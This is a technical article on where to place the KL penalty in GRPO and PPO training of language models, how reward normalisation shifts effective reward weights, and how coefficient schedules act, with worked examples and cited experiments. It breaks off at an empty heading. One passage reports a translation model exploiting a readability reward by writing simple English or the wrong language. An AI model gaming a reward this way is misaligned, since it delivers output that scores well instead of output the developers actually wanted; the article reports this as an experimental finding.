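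In the loss, k3 pulls the policy towards the reference too weakly on responses that the policy makes more likely than the reference does, and too strongly on responses it makes less likely. For a response that is 10 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, the k3 pull is 0.9 and the true pull is 2.3. For a response that is a tenth as likely, the k3 pull is 9 and the true pull is still 2.3. At a ratio of 1.1 the two nearly agree, with a k3 pull of 0.091 and a true pull of 0.095, so the difference matters little while the policy is close to the reference.

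Putting k3 in the reward creates positive feedback. In the 80/20 example, k3 is 0.584 for the rare response and 0.095 for the common one, so subtracting k3 from the reward penalises the rare response more and makes it even rarer. With k1, the rare response would receive a bonus of 0.916β, which pulls it back towards its reference probability.

Clamping negative values of k1 to zero, as the AlpacaFarm code does, is a smaller change that can also remove this bonus. It reduces the noise but biases the estimate, as the 2023 study of low-rank adaptation notes. In the 80/20 example, it raises the average from 0.193 to 0.376. The effect on the optimum is larger. With rewards of 1 and 0, equal reference probabilities and β = 0.25, the tilted optimum produces the worse response 1.8% of the time. With the clamp, the better response always has a penalised reward of at least 0.83 and the worse one stays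 at 0, so training drives the probability of the worse response to zero.

### The optimum with k3 in the loss

For whole responses, k3 in the loss maximises average reward minus β · KL(π_ref ‖ π). The divergence equals a constant minus Σ π_ref(y) log π(y). At the maximum, shifting probability between responses cannot help, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same number c for every response:

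R(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = c

Solving for the policy gives

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − R(y))

The constant c must be larger than the highest reward, and only one such value makes the probabilities sum to 1. Replacing the reward R with the advantage A shifts c by the same amount and leaves the policy unchanged, so it can also be written as β π_ref / (c − A) with the shifted c. The tilted optimum multiplies π_ref by an exponential of the reward instead of this reciprocal.

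For two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 1 and 0 and β = 0.25, the probabilities are 0.125/(c − 1) and 0.125/c. They sum to 1 when c ≈ 1.1404, so the better response has a probability of 0.125/0.1404, or 89.0%. The tilted optimum gives it 98.2%.

This result agrees with the closed form that Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive for groups of two. In such a group, GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1 whenever the rewards differ, which makes the gap between the two expected advantages exactly 1, as in the example. If p is the reference probability of the better response, its final probability is

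½ [1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βp)]

With β = 0.25 and p = 0.5, this is also 89.0%. Their formula for very large groups gives 98.5%, but that increase comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation, not from the penalty.

Lowering β has a much weaker effect than it does at the tilted optimum. The next table uses the same two responses. Because the reward gap is 1, the effective weight is the difference between the two responses' log ratios:

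| β | Worse response, tilted | Worse response, k3 in the loss | Effective weight, tilted | Effective weight, k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.3% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 11.0% | 4 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 4.8% | 10 | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000002% | 2.4% | 20 | 3.7 |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the reward's effective weight at the tilted optimum, where the policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(reward/β). If the KL penalty is instead applied in the loss with the k3 estimator, halving β adds about 0.7 to the log-odds of the better response over the worse one, which roughly halves the frequency of the worse response.

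k3 in the loss is sometimes a weaker penalty than KL in the reward. On a prompt that the reference answers correctly only 0.1% of the time, the tilted optimum at β = 0.25 reaches 5.2%, while k3 in the loss reaches 75.0%. The opposite divergence averages over the reference's responses, so it mainly penalises the policy for making the reference's usual responses unlikely. Moving from 0.1% to 75% raises that divergence to 1.4 nats, but raises ordinary KL to 4.6 nats.

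Vojnovic and Yun show that with groups of two and fixed rewards, the better of two answers ends training with a probability of at least 1 − β, however unlikely it was under the reference model. At β = 0.04, the default in the TRL library when they wrote, this minimum is 96%. They conclude that the reward may largely determine the result. The formula describes the end of training, though, and if the better answer is so rare that the policy never samples it, its probability will not reach this minimum.

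Noise can also keep a run from reaching this optimum. If a response has a reference probability of 10% and the policy gives it once in 10,000 samples, r is 1,000. Nearly all batches don't contain the response and exert no direct pull on its probability, while the occasional batch that does contain it exerts a very large pull. Liu and colleagues warn that k3 can have infinite variance when the policy and reference distributions have very different tails.

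Tang and Munos simulated training on problems with 100 possible responses, where they could compute both optima. With k3 in the loss, drawing more samples per update brought the policy closer to the reciprocal optimum, while its distance from the tilted optimum levelled off. With an estimate of the true gradient, more samples brought the policy closer to the tilted optimum. With k1 in the loss and no reward, the policy drifted further from the reference.

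### Reward terms no longer separate

At the tilted optimum each reward term has its own factor, but a reciprocal doesn't split in this way. Take correctness with a nominal weight of 1, brevity with 0.2, β = 0.25, and four responses that the reference finds equally likely:

| Response | Total reward | Tilted optimum | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 1.2 | 67.8% | 68.0% |
| Correct and long | 1.0 | 30.4% | 21.4% |
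| Wrong and brief | 0.2 | 1.2% | 5.7% |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0.6% | 4.8% |

At the tilted optimum, brevity multiplies the odds by 2.2 whether the answer is correct or wrong. With k3 in the loss, it multiplies them by 3.2 among correct answers and by only 1.2 among wrong ones. Similarly, correctness multiplies the odds by 11.9 among brief answers and by 4.4 among long ones. Without the brevity term, the factor for correctness would be 8.1 at either length.

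The pattern follows from the derivative of the log ratio with respect to reward term i, which is w_i/(c − R) = (w_i/β) · (π/π_ref). A term therefore has the most influence on responses that the policy already favours relative to the reference, and raising a response's other rewards increases the term's influence on it. The ratio between two terms' derivatives is still w_i/w_j for any one response, but neither term has a single effective weight across responses.

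This matters for the regression that estimates effective weights from a checkpoint. If a run has converged with k3 in the loss, the log ratio is not linear in the reward terms, and the slopes will depend on which responses the developer includes. The inverse probability ratio is linear:

π_ref/π = (c − Σ w_i r_i)/β

In the four-response example, π_ref/π is 0.37, 1.17, 4.37 and 5.17 from top to bottom. Brevity lowers the ratio by 0.8 whether or not the answer is correct, and correctness lowers it by 4.0. These differences are exactly the nominal weights divided by β. The regression is practical only for very short answers, because over hundreds of tokens the ratio spans many orders of magnitude.

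### From whole responses to tokens

GRPO applies the k3 estimator to each token and combines the results. The token estimates sum to the correct KL for the response, but Tang and Munos show that differentiating this sum as a loss gives the wrong gradient, because it ignores how each token affects the KL of later ones.

Suppose a response starts with either token A or token B. After A, the policy continues exactly as the reference would. After B, it accumulates another 2 nats of KL. At β = 0.1, the true gradient includes a penalty of 0.2 on choosing B for this later KL. A token-level loss omits that penalty, even with k2. Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss is equivalent to k1 in the reward by treating a response as a single action. The equivalence therefore requires squaring the log ratio of the whole response. Squaring each token's log ratio separately gives only part of the gradient.

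With k3, the token-level loss corresponds to the opposite divergence for each next token, but averaged over text the policy wrote. Tang and Munos note that the gradient of this loss is not part of the gradient of any divergence between whole responses. The reciprocal formula is therefore exact for one-token answers, but for longer responses it is only a guide to how each next-token choice behaves.

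Their language-model experiments suggest that this matters when the policy is far from the reference. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001. k3 in the loss and the true token-level gradient gave similar curves of reward against KL, which they attribute to the policy staying near the reference. They then removed the reward and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, which served as the reference. These models start far apart, and k3 in the loss barely reduced the KL. The true token-level gradient did reduce it, and the gradient for whole responses reduced it faster.

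### Training with four combinations

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, ran the most direct comparison of placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, rewarding correct final answers and testing β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Every update used five fresh responses per prompt, and the baseline for each response was the average reward of the other four. They did not divide by the standard deviation, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty better than a GRPO run would.

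| Combination | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | True KL gradient | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | True gradient minus that of the opposite divergence | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Opposite divergence for each token | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1, while Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1. Stable runs performed much like runs without a penalty, as expected when the penalty's average gradient is zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that noise from the k1 term caused the instability. The collapse with k3 in the reward fits the positive feedback described earlier, though they attribute it more generally to bias and variance.

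They then compared the two stable combinations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored an average of 6.21% higher on mathematics tests and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on the science questions. These are relative improvements, so a gain of 6.21% on a score of 60% adds 3.7 percentage points.

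The same β can produce penalties of different strength, which complicates the comparison. Raising β reduced performance for both combinations, so the one that restrained the policy less would have had an advantage regardless of the quality of its gradient. The policy trained with k3 in the loss did stay closer to the reference when KL was measured in the opposite direction, and it kept more entropy. Shah and colleagues say these measurements do not explain the difference in performance. Comparing the two combinations at equal KL, or each at its own best β, would separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of the penalty's strength.

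Another experiment partly separates the effect of placement from the effect of the gradient. Adding the same estimate to both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the full gradient, so the gradient is correct for k3 as well as for k1. After 150 steps with Qwen at β = 0.1, all the combinations with a correct gradient performed better than k3 placed only in the loss. k1 in the reward did best on mathematics, and k3 in both places did best on the other subjects. A correct gradient therefore seems to matter more than placement, at least for this model and β.

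The results don't show that a developer should use a KL penalty at all. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the run without one performed best.

### Does the penalty make advantages noisier?

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, recommend the opposite placement. They train models to reason about images and text, and they keep the penalty in the loss because they expect it to add noise to the advantages if it is in the reward. Suppose each response in a group of N has a reward S and a measured KL of K. Moving the penalty into the reward, with a coefficient β, changes the variance of the advantage by

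(1 − 1/N) · [β² Var(K) − 2β Cov(S, K)]

If rewards and KL are uncorrelated, the second term is zero and the penalty always increases the variance. For example, a reward of 1 or 0 with a 50% success rate has a variance of 0.25. If the log ratio varies between responses with a standard deviation of 5 nats, a penalty with β = 0.05 adds 0.0625 to the variance, a 25% increase.

The assumption that the reward and the log ratio are uncorrelated is reasonable early in training, when the log ratio is mostly noise, but it fails as the policy approaches the tilted optimum. At that optimum, reward minus β times the log ratio is the same for every response. In the example with two responses and β = 0.25, the raw rewards are 1 and 0, but the penalised rewards are 1 − 0.25 × 0.675 = 0.831 and 0 + 0.25 × 3.325 = 0.831. Putting the penalty in the reward therefore reduces the variance of the advantages to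 zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the variance falls when β is between 0 and 2 Cov(S, K)/Var(K), which they call a narrow interval when the covariance is small. At the tilted optimum, this interval runs from 0 to 2β, and the actual coefficient is at its midpoint.

Their formula also averages the KL over the tokens of a response instead of summing it. For a 500-token response, this divides the variance of K by 250,000, so the extra noise would be negligible with the same coefficient.

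Another problem is that the formula includes only noise in the advantage, while a penalty in the loss has its own sampling noise. With k2 in the loss, each response contributes the same log ratio times ∇log π as with k1 in the reward, so moving the penalty into the loss removes none of that noise. The move can add noise, because the baseline no longer subtracts the average penalty. In simulations by Tang and Munos, a baseline for the KL term reduced the noise only marginally, but it clearly sped up learning in the imitation experiment. Shah and colleagues measured gradients on short binary sequences, for which the exact answer is known, and found that k3 had high bias and high variance in both the reward and the loss.

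The experiments in *ARES* do not settle the question either. Adding the KL loss to a GRPO baseline raised the average score on four visual mathematics tests from 53.4 to 54.7, but this loss also varies β with problem difficulty and relaxes the penalty where the model is uncertain, which could explain the gain. Shah and colleagues varied the placement directly, so their results are better evidence on where to put the penalty, although their main comparison covers only two models of similar size trained on one dataset.

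### Training on responses from an older policy

All these gradients are derived for responses sampled from the current policy. But PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch, and asynchronous systems train on responses from a policy several versions old. The standard correction multiplies each response's contribution by ω, the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it.

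When the penalty is in the reward, PPO's update already includes ω, which corrects the penalty along with the reward. The log ratio inside the penalty is usually still computed from the older policy. This leaves out the KL between the current and older policies, whose gradient is zero when the two policies are identical and small while they remain close.

When the penalty is in the loss, programs commonly omit ω, which Liu and colleagues identify as an error. The effect is clearest for k1, whose average gradient without ω is E_old[∇log π]. This is zero only if the current policy is still the one that generated the batch. Minimising k1 lowers the probability of the older policy's outputs, so once the policy has changed, the penalty pushes it further from the older one. Shah and colleagues observed more severe instability with k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the reward, when they made several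 updates per batch. With k1 in the reward, training remained stable when they split batches of 1,024 into groups of 256.

Vojnovic and Yun give a correction for k3: put ω · k3 in the loss and differentiate both factors. Averaged over the older policy's responses, ω · k3 equals the current policy's KL exactly. Because ∇ω = ω ∇log π, the gradient for each response is

∇(ω k3) = ω [k3 + 1 − r] ∇log π = ω log(π/π_ref) ∇log π

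This is the true KL gradient with the sampling correction, and the optimum again has an exponential form. The correction matters even when the responses come from the current policy, because ω then equals 1 but its gradient isn't zero. That gradient supplies the term that is missing when k3 is used in the loss without the correction. Weighting k1 in the same way also gives the right average, but it leaves an extra ω ∇log π for each response, which only adds noise. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses more generally which weights each KL variant needs when the samples come from another policy.

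For long responses, the exact correction is often too noisy to use because ω is a product of per-token ratios, so small differences accumulate. If the logs of these ratios are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.05, their sum over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 1.6, and weights as low as 0.2 or as high as 5 are routine. Programs therefore weight each token by its own ratio, which is much less noisy but gives an exact gradient only for the token-level KL.

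The squared penalty offers a way to avoid ω altogether. Tang and Munos note that it is the only penalty that leaves the optimal policy unchanged when another policy wrote the samples. If neither the reward nor the penalty uses ω, the update multiplies each response's ∇log π by

R − b − β log(π/π_ref)

where b is a baseline. At the tilted optimum this is zero for every response, whichever policy wrote it, provided that b equals the constant value of the penalised reward. With a different b, the contributions may not cancel, so the baseline is no longer just a way to reduce noise.

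The evidence for heavily delayed training covers only the uncorrected combinations. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on a number puzzle at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, with β = 0.005. Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept training stable in cases where it was unstable without a penalty, even though neither gives the exact gradient in this setting. The researchers found the same with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10, where k1 in the reward again scored higher on every test.

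## How reward normalisation changes the effective weights

When GRPO normalises rewards, subtracting the group's mean does not affect the optimum, but dividing by the group's standard deviation, s, does. If the KL penalty is in the loss, only the reward is divided by s, so the objective for one prompt becomes

E[R]/s − β · KL = (1/s) · (E[R] − βs · KL)

The factor 1/s outside the bracket changes how fast the policy moves. The KL coefficient inside the bracket becomes βs, so reward term i has an effective weight of w_i/(βs) at the optimum. Vojnovic and Yun describe βs as an effective regularisation constant. This constant shrinks as the policy concentrates on one answer, because the rewards in a group then vary less.

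### Pass/fail rewards

A reward of 1 or 0 with success rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). With β = 0.04 and a nominal weight of 1, the effective weight on correctness is:

| Success rate | s | βs | Effective weight, very large groups | Effective weight, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.02 | 50 | 46 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.012 | 83 | 58 |
| 99% | 0.0995 | 0.004 | 251 | 65 |

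Without the division, the weight would be 25 at every success rate in very large groups. With it, the weight rises as the model comes to solve a prompt nearly every time, even though β stays fixed, and it differs between prompts in the same batch. The weights at success rates of 10% and 1% are the same as at 90% and 99% respectively, so the penalty is relatively weakest on prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

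Small groups limit this effect. At a 99% success rate, 92% of groups of eight contain only correct answers and have no reward gradient. The others contain at least one wrong answer, so their standard deviation is at least 0.33, well above the 0.0995 for individual responses at that success rate. Averaged over all groups of size G, the effective weight cannot exceed √(G − 1)/β. At β = 0.04, this limit is 66 for groups of 8, 97 for 16 and 198 for 64. Increasing the group size, which developers usually do to reduce noise, therefore also weakens the KL penalty on nearly solved prompts.

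### Mroueh's success-rate recursion

A higher success rate raises the effective weight, which raises the success rate again. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, follows this feedback in rounds. Each round takes the standard deviation from the previous policy, solves the KL-penalised problem exactly, and passes the new success rate to the next round:

log-odds(p_n) = log-odds(p_ref) + 1/(β √(p_{n−1}(1 − p_{n−1}) + ε))

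Here p_ref is the reference model's success rate, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Mroueh proves that the recursion can settle only at success rates above p_ref.

In the two-response example with β = 0.25, the standard deviation s is 0.5 in the first round, so the effective weight is 8. This gives the better response a probability of 99.97%, compared with 98.2% at the tilted optimum. The standard deviation then falls to about 0.02, which raises the next effective weight to over 200 and reduces the worse response's probability to almost zero.

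A large enough β stops this runaway. If the reference succeeds half the time, the recursion can settle short of near-certain success only when β is above about 1.5. At β = 2, gradual training settles at 76%, compared with 62% without the division. If the reference succeeds 10% of the time, lowering β raises the settled success rate smoothly to about 79%, at β = 0.70. At any lower β, the rate jumps to almost 100%, so no β makes the run settle at 90%. Vojnovic and Yun also find that, with very large groups and a true KL gradient, training leads to certain success at small β and to one of two possible success rates at large β. In groups of eight, the limit on the effective weight removes the jump in the 10% example, and β = 0.53 gives 90%.

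This complicates Dymetman's proposal to choose β from a target success rate, which gave β = 0.23 for the same case. He describes GRPO as optimising exactly the KL-penalised average reward, but that is true only if the algorithm omits the division.

Mroueh tested the recursion by training a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, using groups of 16 and β = 0.1. Average success on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Success rates on individual questions sometimes rose quickly to 100% and sometimes oscillated. They hardly moved on questions where the base model never succeeded. The average distance between the success rates and their predicted fixed points shrank and then levelled off, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors.

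This is weak evidence for the formula. At β = 0.1, the formula predicts almost 100% on practically any question the base model sometimes solves. The final average was 37.5%, so either the base model never solved most of the questions, or the run stopped far from its resting points, or both. The experiment also had no comparison run without the division.

### Removing the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the uneven weighting of prompts a question-level difficulty bias. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also corrects a separate bias caused by dividing each response's loss by its length. Vojnovic and Yun show that only subtracting the mean gives the ordinary RLHF reward term multiplied by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. The factor appears because each response's own reward is part of the mean. With groups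 of eight and β = 0.04, the effective weight under a true KL gradient is therefore 21.9 at every success rate.

How much dividing by the group's standard deviation distorts learning depends on the measure used. If seven of eight answers are correct, the division changes the wrong answer's advantage from −0.875 to −2.65, a factor of 3. In an evenly split group, the factor is 2. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that GRPO puts the most emphasis on prompts where nearly all answers are correct or nearly all are wrong.

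That is true of individual advantages but not of the prompt's total update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for pass/fail rewards the size of GRPO's update equals the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its update is proportional to the standard deviation squared. An evenly split group's update is therefore 1.5 times as large as the seven-to-one group's under GRPO, and 2.3 times as large under Dr. GRPO.

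A developer who wants the model to learn hard problems may prefer to keep GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In very large groups, a prompt with a 1% success rate produces an update a fifth as large as one with a 50% success rate under GRPO, but only a twenty-fifth as large under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. However, the division gives prompts with a 99% success rate the same boost, and it reduces the relative weight of the KL penalty on both the hard and the easy prompts.

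The division also makes the update independent of the reward's units, which helps with a reward model but not with a single 0/1 check.

### A penalty inside the normalised reward

If the code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before normalising, dividing by the standard deviation scales both by the same factor. Their ratio within a group stays the same, and the average update is still zero at the tilted optimum. But all responses have the same penalised reward at that optimum, so as the policy approaches it, the standard deviation tends to zero and dividing by it enlarges whatever differences remain.

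In the two-response example, the optimal probability of the better response is 98.2%. At 98.0%, the penalised rewards are 0.832 and 0.805, a gap of 0.027. Dividing by the standard deviation in a very large group increases the gap to 7.1, the same as if the rewards had differed by 1. At 98.4%, the gap reverses, and its size after division is about 8. With a step size of η = 0.05, each update moves the log-odds by almost 0.4, so the policy repeatedly overshoots the optimum instead of settling there.

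Groups with equal rewards cause a larger distortion. Suppose every response in a group is correct, β = 0.001, and the log ratios have a standard deviation of 5 nats. The penalised rewards then have a standard deviation of 0.005, and dividing by it scales them up by a factor of 200. The effective penalty coefficient is therefore 0.2, compared with about 0.002 in a group where half the answers are wrong. Since all the answers being compared are correct, the penalty does not directly favour wrong ones, but it pulls the mix of correct answers towards the reference model's mix. If most of the variation in the log ratios is noise, that noise produces full-sized updates.

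One remedy is to add to the denominator a constant that is large compared with the noise. Another is to use a single standard deviation for the whole batch, which includes both solved and unsolved prompts. Many PPO implementations normalise advantages this way. Their advantages already include the KL penalty, so the rescaling doesn't change the penalty's weight relative to the reward.

### Several reward terms

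GRPO normally adds the weighted rewards and then divides by the standard deviation of the total. This scales every term in a group by the same factor, so correctness with a nominal weight of 1 still counts five times as much as brevity with a weight of 0.2.

The ratio can change when one term is constant across the group. Suppose all four answers to a prompt are correct and two are brief. The total rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if brevity had a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.2. When every answer is correct, or every answer is wrong, only brevity varies, and normalisation cancels its nominal weight completely.

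The alternative is to divide each term by its own standard deviation before adding them. Term i then has an effective weight of w_i/(βs_i), so the relative weight of two terms depends on how much each still varies. Suppose correctness and format have equal nominal weights and both start at a 50% success rate, then rise to 95% and 99% respectively. Their standard deviations fall to 0.218 and 0.0995, so format's weight relative to correctness rises from 1 to 2.2, even though the model has more room to improve on correctness.

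The relative weight also depends on group size. It rises only to about 1.6 in groups of 64, and only to 1.05 in groups of eight, because the standard deviation of a group of eight cannot be small unless it is zero.

### Experiments with per-term normalisation

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) and *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) both divide each reward term by its standard deviation before adding the terms. Ichihara and colleagues start from the correlation between a reward term and the final advantage. In GRPO, when the terms are independent and the groups are large, this correlation equals the term's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 therefore have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation first makes both correlations 0.71.

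Their translation experiments show what can happen when the spreads differ. They trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability score varied more. These are the results for Llama 3.2, where the win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model to the base model:

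| | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The model trained with GRPO learned to answer in simple English, which the readability formula scored highly. For translation into Chinese, 69% of GRPO's outputs and 71% of Dr. GRPO's were not in Chinese, compared with 6% for MO-GRPO. Dr. GRPO removes the division, but this did not help because the readability score still had the larger spread.

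Per-term normalisation limited the damage from an exploitable reward, but the defect in the reward mattered at least as much as its scale. When the team added a large penalty for text that was not in Chinese, GRPO's win rate rose from 33% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74%.

Equal weighting can also prevent learning when rewards conflict. On an instruction-following task, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that favours long answers with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 and Dr. GRPO raised it to 6.24, but both lowered the length reward. With MO-GRPO, which weights the two rewards equally, the score was 5.51. Ichihara and colleagues consider staying near the base model the right result when two important rewards conflict. A developer who cared mainly about the reward-model score would see no improvement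 and would need unequal weights. Ichihara and colleagues leave unequal weights to future work, and they used no human judges.

After the per-term division, NVIDIA's GDPO also normalises the summed advantages over the whole batch, so that their size does not grow with the number of reward terms. Some runs failed to converge without this step. The extra division applies equally to all terms and prompts, but it can still change their weight relative to a KL penalty in the loss. If two independent terms vary in every group, the batch standard deviation is √2. If each term later varies in only a fifth of the groups, the standard deviation falls to 0.63, and both effective weights rise by another factor of 2.2.

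Liu and colleagues argue for GDPO because it distinguishes combinations of rewards that GRPO treats alike, not because of drift in the weights. In a group of two responses with two pass/fail rewards, GRPO gives the better response the same advantage whether it wins on both rewards or only one. GDPO gives it twice the advantage when it wins on both. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation also separates these two cases, but in larger groups it distinguishes far fewer combinations than GDPO does.

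They compared all three methods on tool use. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 for 100 steps with four responses per question, a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. Averages over five runs were:

| | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

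The 0% result is the best evidence here for keeping some form of division. Liu and colleagues attribute it to unstable training. The reward ranges suggest a more specific cause, because correctness spans six points and format only one. When responses have equal correctness, GRPO's division enlarges small format differences, and removing the division removes this effect. The test did not include a higher nominal weight on format, which might have solved the problem without any division. The result is also not evidence against Dr. GRPO with a single reward. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model trained with several rewards, also dropped the division.

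### Why lowering a nominal weight may do nothing

The second GDPO experiment used one reward for correct answers to mathematics problems and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a hard competition test, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored 55.4% before training and exceeded the limit in 86% of answers. Training with GRPO reduced these figures to 50.2% and 2.1%, and training with GDPO reduced them to 53.1% and 0.2%. GRPO was slightly more accurate on several easier tests, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO consistently does better.

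The lower rate of long answers fits the change in weights. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct and one exceeds the length limit, with no correlation between the two rewards. Under GRPO, exceeding the limit lowers an answer's advantage by 1.8, the same amount as being wrong. With per-term division, exceeding the limit lowers it by 4.1, about twice as much as being wrong.

Liu and colleagues then reduced the nominal weight of the length reward while keeping correctness at 1. They repeated the sweep with a conditional version that rewarded short answers only if they were correct. The table gives the share of AIME answers over the limit:

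| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

Halving the weight of the original length reward made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to satisfy than correctness. For GRPO, another factor was probably that nominal weights can cancel. When every answer to a hard problem is wrong, length is the only reward that varies, so its weight has no effect. Weights don't cancel this way in GDPO, but the KL coefficient was only 0.0005, so even a nominal weight of 0.25 can still produce an effective weight of around 1,000. That is far more than is needed to bring the pass rate on a pass/fail reward close to 100%.

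The conditional reward removes the pressure for short answers on problems where every attempt is wrong. Long answers became more common, and lowering the weight made them even more common in every case, though only slightly for GDPO below 0.75. AIME accuracy at a weight of 1 rose to 53.3% for GRPO and 57.7% for GDPO. Changing when a reward applies was therefore more effective than changing its weight.

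Other developers have since adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for example, uses it with a KL penalty to train a search agent. In such a run, the weights in the configuration file apply per standard deviation of each reward, so the effective weight per point of reward can change during training.

### One-time and running normalisation

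In early RLHF work, Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model once, shifting and scaling its scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's responses. The scaling divides by the original scores' standard deviation on those responses, s_0, which stays fixed, so the effective weight is w/(βs_0) at every step. Normalising a retrained reward model in the same way stops a wider spread of scores from weakening the KL penalty.

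Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 describes whitening the reward scores, or rescaling them to mean 0 and variance 1, partly to balance them against the KL penalty. The training code subtracted the penalty after whitening the scores, so the penalty was part of the reward but was not divided by their standard deviation, s. The effective coefficient relative to the raw scores was therefore βs, as it is for GRPO with the penalty in the loss.

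Running normalisation recomputes s from the current policy's responses. Whether this changes the weights depends on the reward's distribution. Tilting a normally distributed reward moves its average but leaves its standard deviation unchanged, so a running scale would stay at its starting value. The standard deviation of a pass/fail reward changes with the success rate. If the reference succeeds half the time and β = 0.04, one-time normalisation gives an effective weight of 50 throughout, while a running scale in very large groups raises it to 251 at 99% success. Reward models whose scores level off near a maximum should fall in between. A controller with a KL target eventually cancels any drift common to all terms and prompts, but not a change in their relative weights.

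A standard deviation computed over many prompts also includes differences between the prompts' average scores, which don't affect the optimum. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each prompt and the prompt averages have a standard deviation of 1, the overall standard deviation is 1.12. Dividing by 1.12 gives score differences within a prompt less than half the weight that per-prompt division would. Changing the mix of prompts can therefore change the effective weights even if the policy and the reward model stay the same.

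Ichihara and colleagues compared the two approaches by estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation on translation data from 2021, then holding them fixed during training. The results were only slightly worse than with per-group normalisation, and the model did not exploit the readability score. The team concludes that a reasonable scale matters more than recomputing it for each group. However, fixed statistics require an extra pass over the data before training, and they made learning unstable on other translation data, where the statistics differ between subject areas.

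## Schedules, reference resets and removing the penalty

A coefficient schedule sets the values of β in advance, whereas a controller adjusts β based on the measured KL. Most schedules lower β during training. The effective weight follows the recursion λ_{t+1} = (1 − ηβ_t) λ_t + ηw, so at each step the penalty removes a fraction ηβ_t of the accumulated weight λ_t. The same β therefore removes little at the start of a run, when λ is close to zero, and much more near the end.

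Take η = 0.05, a nominal weight of 1, and 400 steps with an average β of 0.06:

| Plan | λ after 200 steps | λ after 400 steps | Optimum for the final β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, then 0.02 | 6.3 | 14.2 | 50 |
| 0.06 throughout | 7.5 | 11.7 | 16.7 |
| 0.02, then 0.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 10 |

The falling plan ends with an effective weight almost 50% higher than the rising plan, although both spend 200 steps at each value of β. The order matters because each value of β acts on all the contributions made up to that point, so the last values affect more of them than the first.

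When β falls during training, the policy can end far from the optimum for the final β. In this example it covers 28% of the distance to that optimum. A policy needs about 1/(ηβ) steps to adjust to a new β, so it adjusts more slowly as β falls, taking about 200 steps at β = 0.1 and 1,000 at β = 0.02. If the schedule ends at zero, there is no final optimum, and the weight grows until training stops.

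### Experiments with falling coefficients

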